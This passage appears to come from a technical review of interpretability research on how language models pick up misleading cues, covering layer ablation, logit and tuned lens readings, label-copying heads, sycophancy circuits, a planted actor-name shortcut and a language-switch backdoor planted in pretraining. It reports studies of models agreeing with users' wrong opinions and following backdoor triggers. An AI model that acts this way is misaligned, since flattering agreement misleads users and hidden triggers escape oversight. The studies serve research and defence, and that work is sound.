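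In a similar experiment on BIG-Bench, deleting fewer layers did more damage. TALE had deleted eleven of Llama's layers with accuracy unchanged at 75.2%. When Naim and colleagues deleted only five of those eleven (18, 21, 22, 28 and 32), accuracy fell to 67.2%. Deleting the other six as well must have offset the damage, which is plausible if layers correct one another. This means that whether a layer is harmful or useful can depend on which other layers are present.

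Removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense tasks to nearly zero. Because these tasks are multiple-choice, guessing would score much higher. The shortened model had most likely stopped producing valid answers, so the result provides little evidence about which layers are responsible for common sense.

Naim and colleagues also looked for a property that would identify harmful layers in advance. They estimated the mutual information between a layer's output X and the right answer Y,

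I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The estimate dropped sharply at many layers. TALE removed some of these, but deleting all of them made the model perform very badly, so some of the drops seem to be part of normal processing. A drop may also mean only that a layer has rewritten the information in a form that the estimator, itself a trained network, reads less well.

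### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, studies when layer removal helps. In a fully controlled task, they first trained a 12-layer transformer to infer a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, from example points in the prompt, with a and b between −1 and 1. On new lines from that range, TALE could not remove any layer without worsening performance. When a and b ranged from −2 to 2, layer removal lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344, but on the original range the shortened model's error was 0.0118, nearly 1,500 times the intact model's.

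Large models behaved similarly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.5% on MATH500, and removing layers did not improve this score. But removing layers raised its score on mathematics questions from MMLU from 36.7% to 44.1%. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B also did not improve on MATH500, but its score on the MMLU questions rose from 47.0% to 54.0%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a layer's usefulness depends on the kind of input as well as the task.

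The reason the MMLU questions were unfamiliar is less clear. A model that solves most of MATH500 but does little better than guessing on four-option questions may be struggling with multiple choice more than with mathematics. The earlier TALE results don't entirely fit the pattern either. When Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for particular benchmarks and then removed layers, accuracy still rose from 85.0% to 86.7% on Winogrande and from 42.7% to 50.9% on GSM8K.

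Sharma and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which unfamiliar inputs change the typical distances between the model's internal vectors, and removing the right layers brings those distances closer to their values on familiar inputs. In the straight-line task, removal shrank the distances for one change of range and enlarged them for the opposite change, so it was not simply damping large activations. To test whether distorted distances lower accuracy, they kept layer 23 of the mathematics model and inserted a matrix after it that approximately reversed its effect. Accuracy on high-school mathematics was 37.5%, compared with 37.8% without the layer and 36.0% for the intact model. But reversing a layer's effect is nearly the same as removing the layer, so the similar accuracies do not show that the distances caused the improvement.

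The layers TALE removed in these experiments helped on familiar data and did harm elsewhere, as a layer that carried the overlap rule would. But the straight-line task contains no spurious signal, because the points in the prompt determine the line exactly. The layers removed for that task apparently became harmful because training had tuned them to a narrower range of lines. If expecting small coefficients counted as a shortcut, so would almost any regularity a model learns.

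### Where models tolerate removal

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped and reordered layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining it. The model still performed fairly well when they skipped a single middle layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, but not when they changed the first or last few layers. The middle layers also produced similar vectors, which suggests that they share a format and can use one another's output, even though each was trained on the output of the layer just before it.

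Sun and colleagues then altered longer stretches of the middle layers. Replacing the whole stretch with copies of the central layer did the most damage. Skipping it did less, and running its layers in reverse or random order did less still. The layers are therefore not interchangeable, but each can contribute something useful even out of order. Performance declined most steeply on arithmetic and abstract reasoning. In one example, a version that ran middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

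Layers in the second half of a model seem to depend on one another especially little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mainly on ten GSM8K problems. If c is what a later layer normally adds to the residual stream, and c′ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing, the relative change is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

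Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less and barely affected the predictions for later tokens, but it altered the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. They infer that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction, with each layer working largely independently.

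That may explain why TALE found most of Llama's harmful layers in the second half when the answer was a single letter or word. Removing one late adjustment could change the answer when the top options are nearly tied, while leaving the earlier computation intact. The adjustment might reflect a shortcut, a fixed preference for one letter, or sound evidence that misled the model on these questions.

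### The layers that mathematics needs

A few layers matter much more than the rest. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed each layer in turn in four versions of Llama 3.1 8B and four of Qwen 2.5 7B. These were the base models and versions further trained by instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model, or reinforcement learning. Outside the first few layers, accuracy on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500 fell most, by 60–80%, when they zeroed layer 15 or 18 in Llama or layer 23 in Qwen (counting from 0). This pattern largely held across the versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

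The damaged models still wrote fluently. Without layer 15, the base Llama model correctly set out to divide 20 minutes by 8 pages but gave the result as 4 minutes per page. In Llama's layer 18, the MLP accounted for nearly all of the loss, while in layer 15 both attention and the MLP mattered.

Layer 18 in this numbering is layer 19 in TALE's. TALE removed it from Llama as part of the sets of layers whose removal raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. A general defect in the layer could not explain why it is among the most useful for mathematics while the model does slightly better on some science and commonsense questions without it and the other removed layers.

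### How scoring changes the answer

The scoring method also affects which layers look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. The first compared the probabilities of the answer options, the second compared the probabilities of possible continuations, and the third used the answer in generated text. Only the earliest layers mattered much under the two probability-based methods, but removing middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially when the model had to generate its answer.

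Mathematics tasks show a similar contrast. On MathQA, which is scored from the probabilities of the answer options, removing any single layer lowered Llama's ordinary accuracy by at most about 6 points. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy, sometimes by 50 points or more. The models and questions also differ, so the scoring method is not the only possible reason.

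Long answers can also magnify a small loss. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 80%. Accuracy then falls by 18 points on a one-step question, but from 82% to 11% on a ten-step solution in which every step must be right. Some layers that look critical for mathematics may therefore contribute only moderately to each step, and the short answers in TriviaQA would hide a loss of that size.

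Even on a single benchmark, it can be uncertain which layers a model relies on. In one set of experiments, which included Llama 3.1 8B with eight worked examples, Song and colleagues describe performance on GSM8K as relying on middle and deep layers. In another, which prompted the same model to reason step by step, they describe it as relying on shallow and middle layers.

### Higher accuracy, unknown reliance

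Removing a layer measures its net effect, which is the number of answers the model gets right only with the layer minus the number it gets right only without it. The result is specific to the model, task, prompt and scoring method. None of these studies separated questions where a cue points to the right answer from those where it points to a wrong one, so none measured reliance on a spurious signal.

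Accuracy can rise by the same amount whether reliance on a shortcut increases or decreases. In this invented example, a cue points to the right answer in 900 of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct where the cue is right (of 900) | Correct where the cue is wrong (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 720 | 60 | 78% |
| Without layer P | 810 | 20 | 83% |
| Without layer Q | 760 | 70 | 83% |

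TALE would class both layers as equally harmful. But removing layer P makes the model follow the cue much more, which suggests that the layer had been suppressing the shortcut. Removing layer Q improves the model's performance even where the cue misleads, which is consistent with that layer having contributed to the shortcut.

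## Reading the answer before the last layer

Researchers can control a cue by putting it in the prompt. If the worked examples have consistently wrong labels, a model that copies them follows a shortcut learned from the context, and the researchers know which answer that shortcut gives. They can then read the model's leading answer after each layer and see where it becomes the shortcut's answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, did this with models such as GPT-J and found that late attention heads do much of the copying. Later experiments on newer models suggest that the misleading information often arrives several layers before these readings show it.

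### The logit lens

The logit lens treats h_ℓ, the residual stream vector after layer ℓ, as if it were the final one:

logits_ℓ = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here W is the output matrix and Norm is the normalisation just before it. Reading GPT-J after layer 16 of 28 is therefore the same as ablating the last 12 layers together. If the early reading is more accurate than the final answer, those layers are jointly harmful on these questions. (The TALE experiments also found that an intermediate layer can beat the last.)

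Unlike a probe, the lens requires no training. Halawi and colleagues consider a correct reading stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the answer must lie along a direction the model itself uses for its output.

### Worked examples with wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues used 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topic. Each prompt gave up to 40 labelled examples and then a new input. In one version every label was correct, and in the other the labels were permuted so that each class consistently had another class's label (every plant might be labelled "sport", for instance).

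With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower under permuted labels than under correct ones. On datasets with more than two classes, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, about twice as often as without examples. This means it was mostly copying the examples rather than making random errors.

Accuracy was similar under both prompts in the early layers, then split sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 (counting from 1) for all but two datasets. The split came around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. After the critical layer, accuracy kept improving with correct labels but declined with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking. For Llama 2 7B, reading the answer after layer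 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets when the labels were wrong.

To find out which components caused the decline, Halawi and colleagues zeroed whole late layers, only their attention heads, or only their MLPs. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
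|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered almost exactly as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. Late attention thus lowers accuracy when the examples are wrong and has little effect when they are right. GPT2-XL shows a smaller version of this pattern. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and is the largest of the three models, no removal changed accuracy under permuted labels by as much as one standard error.

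Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the damage from permuted labels. The gap between correct and permuted labels was 28.1 points in the full model and 16.3 points without the layers after layer 16.

These gains are harder to dismiss than those in PragWorld, because Halawi and colleagues calibrated their accuracy scores. On a dataset with two classes, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability exceeded its median over the whole dataset. Removing a component that pushes every answer equally towards one label shifts the median too, so the calibrated accuracy stays the same. The gains on two-class tasks therefore cannot come from removing a constant bias towards one label, which is the simplest alternative explanation for the gains in PragWorld.

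Copying is less obviously a mistake. Forty examples that all call good films "negative" could reasonably count as instructions for a new naming scheme. To check whether the models were just learning new names, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" in a film-review dataset with "A" and "B", which have no prior connection to sentiment. Under incorrect labels, the middle layers had given above-chance answers with the original words, but they no longer did so with the letters. They had evidently been using the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative", which later layers overrode. This shows a conflict inside the model, but it doesn't establish which answer the writer of such a prompt would want.

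### Heads that copy the wrong label

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and "Ada" appears again, the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. Halawi and colleagues looked for a looser version, which they call a false induction head. When the new input is "beet", such a head attends to the wrong label "sport" that followed earlier vegetables, such as tomato and kale, and raises that label's score. These heads take their cue from the prompt, unlike the heads that respond to planted actor names, which learned theirs in training.

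They ranked heads by a prefix-matching score:

PM = S − D / (K − 1)

Each head's score is S − D/(K − 1), where S is the head's total attention to the labels of examples in the same true class as the new input, D is its total attention to the labels of all other examples, and K is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on same-class labels and a total of 0.2 on the others scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on each class's labels scores 0. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

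Halawi and colleagues selected the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Zeroing these heads on the 14 real datasets shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads had little effect on accuracy under wrong labels. On the toy dataset, the only one used for this check, the five chosen heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for sets of random heads.

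This is much better evidence for a shortcut than a gain from an unexplained ablation. The researchers knew the cue, chose the heads on separate data, compared them with random heads and showed that the chosen heads' output favoured the answer the cue predicted. The small loss under correct labels suggests that GPT-J can mostly classify these texts without copying. The cut was smaller for other kinds of misleading prompt, at 31% when the labels were random and 15% when half of them were correct.

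Most of the gap under permuted labels still remained. Some of it may come from components that the score misses, since a head could carry the wrong labels without attending to them directly from the final input. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models pick up an altered rule for addition and found two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. Zeroing heads might also hide part of the benefit by disrupting later layers, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

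### When the lens misreads a layer

The logit lens can miss an answer in an intermediate layer, because the layer may store it in a different format from the one the output matrix decodes. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix takes the second as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". After layer 5, the vector is (3, 0). The 3 represents "yes", but a later layer has yet to move it to the second position. The lens therefore gives a logit difference of 0 at layer 5, which suggests no preference for either answer, even though the information is already there.

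Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found severe failures of this kind. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the word the model had just read instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically gave some words too much probability. Its average distribution over words differed from that of the model's final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

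Their alternative, the tuned lens, first converts the vector with a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ, which it learns separately for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the invented example, A₅ could swap the two numbers, and the reading would become +3. The offset b_ℓ accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the ordinary lens treats as zero. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible on ordinary text. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the right answer, it has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn the task on its own.

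Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased directions in the residual stream one at a time. The directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to be those that most affected the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). They then used the tuned lens to repeat the false-label experiment on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens does not work. On an inference dataset, accuracy under incorrect examples peaked at 40–45% in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last, which shows that overthinking is not just an artefact of the logit lens.

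The similarity between the two prompts in early layers is weaker evidence, because wrong labels could have changed the early vectors in ways that the lens cannot read. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that residual vectors begin to align with the vocabulary about halfway through a model, which is roughly where GPT-J's critical layer lies. Early readings can also reflect word frequency, so an early preference for "yes" might mean only that the word is common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace with more suitable ones.

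### False examples in newer models

Newer models still follow misleading examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts whose examples consistently apply a pseudoscientific rule. The wording signals that the rule is, for example, someone's personal theory, so the objection about new naming schemes applies less to these prompts. Among answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In smaller Qwen3 models, deleting the examples raised the share of these answers that followed the real rule by 30 percentage points on average, whereas deleting the statement of the theory raised it by only 7.5.

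Li and colleagues found MLP units in layers 33 to 35 of Qwen3-4B (which has 36 layers, counting from 0) that promoted the false answer and became more active when the prompt included the false examples. Restoring their activity to its level without the examples shifted the model towards the real answer, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. MLPs can therefore contribute to this shortcut, although the late ones hardly mattered in GPT-J. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, where a unit's direct effect on the output is easier to interpret, so it could not have found an earlier source.

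In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) searched all layers. Their models had to infer a rule from examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for, and one example followed a different rule from the rest. Without examples the models performed at chance, so the rule that most examples followed determined the right answer. One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and it still did harm alongside seven good examples. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of its new answers followed the bad example.

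The logit lens showed confidence in either rule only in the late layers, but probes detected both rules in the early-to-middle layers. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked for early-to-middle attention heads that concentrate on certain examples and change greatly when one of those is wrong, and for late heads whose direct support for the right rule drops most. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking eight of the early-to-middle heads raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts by 4.6% in relative terms, compared with 2.0% for eight late heads. Masking random heads lowered it by 2.6%. In Qwen3-0.6B, masking five late heads raised accuracy by 10.3%, compared with 1.6% for five earlier heads. So the late heads explain only part of the lost accuracy, and how much they explain varies between models.

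### A user's wrong opinion

A prompt can also mislead a model by stating an opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, logit lens readings for prompts with and without the opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19.

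In overthinking, GPT-J's middle layers gave better answers than its last layer. But with the opinion in the prompt, no layer of Llama strongly favored the right answer, so stopping early would not have recovered it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigated where in the model a user's opinion starts to affect the answer. The study used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. Up to layer 16 (of 32, counting from 0), the logit lens gave each of the four options a probability of about 25%. The probability of the user's option then rose sharply, which by itself would suggest that the opinion first matters at layer 17.

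Activation patching gave a different answer. Chen and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token from the run without the opinion and inserted it into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. Let Δ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the user's answer. The recovery at layer ℓ is

R_ℓ = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. A patch made before the opinion reaches the last token should do nothing, because later heads will write the opinion in again. Recovery began to rise at around layer 12.

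As a control, they wrote prompts with no opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter. Patching on these prompts had almost no effect before layer 17. The model therefore seems to select its answer from layer 17 onwards with or without an opinion in the prompt, but the opinion reaches the last token up to five layers earlier, in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

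A few early attention heads carry it there. Agreement with the user fell from 100% to 13.5% when Chen and colleagues replaced the output of just four of these heads with their output from the run without the opinion. Agreement started at 100% because they kept only questions on which the opinion had changed the answer. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points with the opinion present and lowered it by at most 6 points without the opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread across more heads.

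These heads do not seem to copy words as induction heads do. None of the ten most influential met the study's criteria for an induction head. Eight of them were also among the top ten when the user described the answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Chen and colleagues also moved head outputs into an unrelated question. An early head's output raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of a late, answer-selecting head did. They conclude that the early heads mostly pass on a reference to the user's choice, which later layers turn into an answer. If so, the earlier layers contain no finished answer for the lens to read.

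Other forms of pressure involve partly different heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the top ten early heads were the same. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, applied the tuned lens to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Like the logit lens, it showed no clear preference between answers until the middle layers, so the late appearance of an answer is probably not an artefact of the logit lens's format. But the tuned lens also translates each layer into predicted words, so it could easily miss an answer represented only as "whatever the user chose".

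A model's answer can also change as it writes out its reasoning, as well as from layer to layer. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, Qwen2.5 7B changed 83.9% of its originally correct answers if it had to reply at once, but 20.7% if it first wrote out its reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the figure from 16.0% to 25.1%. Feng and colleagues took tuned lens readings at ten points in the written reasoning of the three open models. In some cases the model favoured its original answer at the start and moved steadily towards the suggested one as it wrote. A layer-by-layer reading at the first word of the response would have missed that change.

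## Tracing a planted shortcut through the network

A misleading example or opinion affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but BERT learned the word-overlap rule in training and applies it to every new sentence pair. Learned cues like this are hard to trace because researchers must first guess what the model picked up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) avoided the guessing in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by planting the cue themselves. They tied actors' names to the sentiment of film reviews, trained GPT-2 to label the reviews as positive or negative, and traced a name's influence through the network.

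### Actor names with a known effect

In their dataset, ActorCorr, some actors' names go with positive reviews and others with negative ones. To measure reliance, Eshuijs and colleagues put a name into reviews that have the opposite label and see how much accuracy falls. In one set of results, accuracy on reviews with one label fell from 84.09% to 54.30%, and on reviews with the other label from 69.91% to 33.43%. The accuracy drop is the average of the two falls:

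((84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)) / 2 = 33.1 points

For the second group, the name costs the model about half of the reviews it would otherwise get right.

This measure avoids the main problem with the gains in PragWorld. A constant bias towards "positive" affects a review whichever name it contains, so it largely cancels in the subtraction. However, a model whose output didn't depend on its input would also have a drop of zero, so the drop is hard to interpret without the model's ordinary accuracy.

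Two properties of the training data affect how strongly the model relies on a name. Frequency is the share of reviews that contain the cue, and purity is the share of those reviews that have the expected label. An actor who appears in 50 reviews, 45 of them positive, has a purity of 90%. The accuracy drop grew with both frequency and purity. The paper's text gives a default frequency of 0.03%, but 72 of 24,862 reviews is 0.3%, so the text is probably wrong by a factor of ten.

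Even at 0.3%, the shortcut would hardly affect overall accuracy. If the names appeared in 0.3% of test reviews and always pointed to the wrong label, a 33-point drop in accuracy on those reviews would lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points. A search that removes layers and measures overall accuracy, like the ones in PragWorld and TALE, would almost certainly miss the components responsible.

### Path patching

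Ordinary activation patching lets a replaced activation affect everything that comes after it. Path patching takes three forward passes and restricts the change to one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver.

1. Run the model on a review that contains the planted name, and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same review with a different name, and store the outputs again.
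3. Return to the first review, but give the receiver the sender's output from the second pass. Hold all other components at their values from the first pass, and let only the receiver respond.

The effect of the route is the resulting change in the logit difference between the two labels. In the first round, the receiver is the model's final output. If h is the sender's output in the first pass and h′ its output in the second, the change is (h′ − h) · d, ignoring normalisation, where d is the direction that separates the labels. A large change means the sender writes the label directly. In the second round, these senders become the receivers, and the search moves to the earlier components that feed them, working backwards from the label to the name.

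Later layers can compensate for a change to one component (self-repair), which can make an important component look unimportant. Holding the other components fixed prevents this, but it can hide an effect that arises only when two routes change together.

An early version of path patching helped make GPT-2 Small one of the best-mapped models. According to *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), researchers combined it with mean ablation to find 26 attention heads that explain how the model identifies indirect objects, such as the person who receives a drink in a sentence about two people.

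Unlike the pairs of conversations patched in PragWorld, the two reviews differ only in a name, which should not affect the label.

A conflict between the cue and the rest of the text can still mislead ordinary activation patching. Jiao and colleagues explain that one head may detect the conflict and a later head may resolve it. Replacing the early head's output with its value from an input without the conflict leaves the later head with nothing to resolve, so the early head wrongly appears to have resolved the conflict itself. Jiao and colleagues therefore identified the late heads by their direct contributions to the logits, which the first round of path patching also measures. Ablating the early heads made the late heads less susceptible to the bad example, as expected if the early heads feed them.

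### From the name to the label

The search in GPT-2 found that MLPs and attention heads play different roles. The first MLP and some later ones enrich the vector at the name's position with information that the name alone did not carry. A few late attention heads, which Eshuijs and colleagues call label heads, then read that vector and push the output towards the label that goes with the name. Like the false induction heads in GPT-J, they are near the output. The strongest is head 2 of layer 11 (counting from 0), the last of the model's 12 layers.

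They call the result a premature decision, even though it happens in the last layer, because "premature" here refers to the order of the words. GPT-2 processes each word using only that word and earlier ones, so the vector at the name's position contains nothing about the text after it. When a label head bases a verdict on that vector, the verdict doesn't reflect the rest of the review, however late in the network the head is. The other words also affect the output, but the name has a direct route to it that bypasses them.

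This route would be hard to find by removing whole layers. The first MLP processes every word of every review, so switching it off would probably impair the model in general. Head 2 shares its layer with eleven other heads and an MLP, so removing the layer would combine all their effects.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested their account by patching only the components they had identified, which restored 57% of the name's effect in one condition and 69% in the other. The remaining 31% to 43% must depend on something outside the circuit. It could be spread over many heads, each too weak to stand out when the search ranks components one at a time, or it could come from combinations that tracing single routes would miss. Averages like these can also hide errors that cancel out, with the circuit overshooting on some reviews and undershooting on others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*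 makes this criticism of the test used for the 26-head circuit.

The exact heads are less certain than the general pattern. In the appendix to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the top heads vary between training runs, so "head 2 of layer 11" describes one trained copy of GPT-2. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined some of the other heads listed there, using prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. It found that head 9 of layer 9 and heads 0 and 10 of layer 10 strongly promote the prompt's version. Head 7 of layer 10, the copy-suppression head, promotes the fact. Heads that already carried information from the context to the output may have been the easiest for training to adapt, although a matching head number does not prove that a head does the same job in both cases.

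### Tracing a verdict back to a word

Knowing the label heads makes it possible to look for shortcuts that nobody planted. Eshuijs and colleagues propose Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces what the label heads write back to the words they read. It relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so its contribution to the logit difference splits into one share per token. For token j, the share is

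s_j = Σ_h α_hj (O_h V_h x_j) · d

where the sum runs over the label heads, α_hj is the attention that head h pays to token j from the last position, x_j is the vector the head reads there, and V_h and O_h are the matrices that turn this vector into the head's output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label head gives 0.5 of its attention to an actor's name, 0.4 to the first word of the review and 0.1 to the word "dull". The vectors it reads from these positions have components of +4, 0 and −3 along d. Multiplying the attention weights by these components gives scores of +2.0 for the name, 0 for the first word and −0.3 for "dull". The first word would seem almost as important as the name if judged by attention weights alone.

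Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two standard ways of scoring words, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and found HTA effective at detecting the planted names. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Both explain the model's final prediction, which the rest of the review also affects. HTA explains only what passes through the chosen heads and needs just one run of the model.

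That narrowness is also a weakness, because HTA misses any part of the shortcut that takes other routes through the network. It also requires identifying the label heads first. Its scores describe positions more than words, since by the last layer the vector at an actor's name also contains some information from the text before it.

Eshuijs and colleagues could also suppress the shortcut by ablating the label heads, which cut the accuracy drop by four-fifths, from 30 points to 6. That is more than the 57% and 69% that the circuit restores, but the figures don't have to match. A prediction changes only when the logit difference changes sign, so a name can still shift the logit difference while flipping few labels.

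This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the accuracy gains in PragWorld, but it comes from a single small model and one kind of cue, deliberately planted through fine-tuning. Later experiments relax each of these conditions.

### A cue planted in pretraining

Fine-tuning makes relatively small changes to a finished network, so it might leave a shortcut in a few late heads even if a cue learned from the start would end up elsewhere. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a cue that the developers of the Gaperon models planted during pretraining. These models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, switch from English to French or German when the input contains a particular sequence of three Latin words. Like the actor names, this harmless backdoor is an arbitrary cue with a known effect, though it isn't a shortcut for a task.

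Lasnier and colleagues patched activations between texts with the real sequence and texts with fake Latin sequences of the same length. The models detected the sequence early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and attention heads nearer the end acted on it. To find out whether these heads were specific to the backdoor, they also searched for heads that respond when the preceding text really is in French or German. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, while chance would give almost none.

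So even a cue learned in pretraining seems to use components that the model already needed. Ablating the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, which suggests that removing the backdoor would damage their German. The same ablation had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default that depends less on these heads.

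### One set of heads for several cues

In larger models, most patching studies of misleading cues use multiple-choice questions, where the cue points to a wrong option. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong answer. They replaced the output of each attention head and MLP, one at a time, with its output on a neutral version of the prompt. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect in every family, and the MLPs mattered much less. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect.

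That head copies whichever answer option it attends to, and the persuasive text changes where it attends. It does not seem to evaluate the passage. Its output falls into four well-separated clusters, one for each option. When persuasion works, the output jumps from the right answer's cluster to the promoted answer's cluster rather than shifting gradually. Sun and colleagues traced the change back to earlier heads that read keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong country, and alter the vectors at the answer options. As with the actor names, early components process the cue and a late one turns it into an answer.

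It is debatable whether the passage counts as a shortcut, since it makes an argument that a reader without firm knowledge might reasonably consider. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) used four cues that are harder to defend as evidence: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. If each cue had its own mechanism, no small group of heads could explain the effects of all four.

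Gupta and colleagues ranked heads by how many wrong answers each one corrected when patched, then patched the top eight together on other questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. When they left one cue out of the ranking, the selected heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes it caused in the two models tested this way. Their strongest heads in Llama and OLMo have the same index numbers as those that Sun and colleagues found with persuasive passages.

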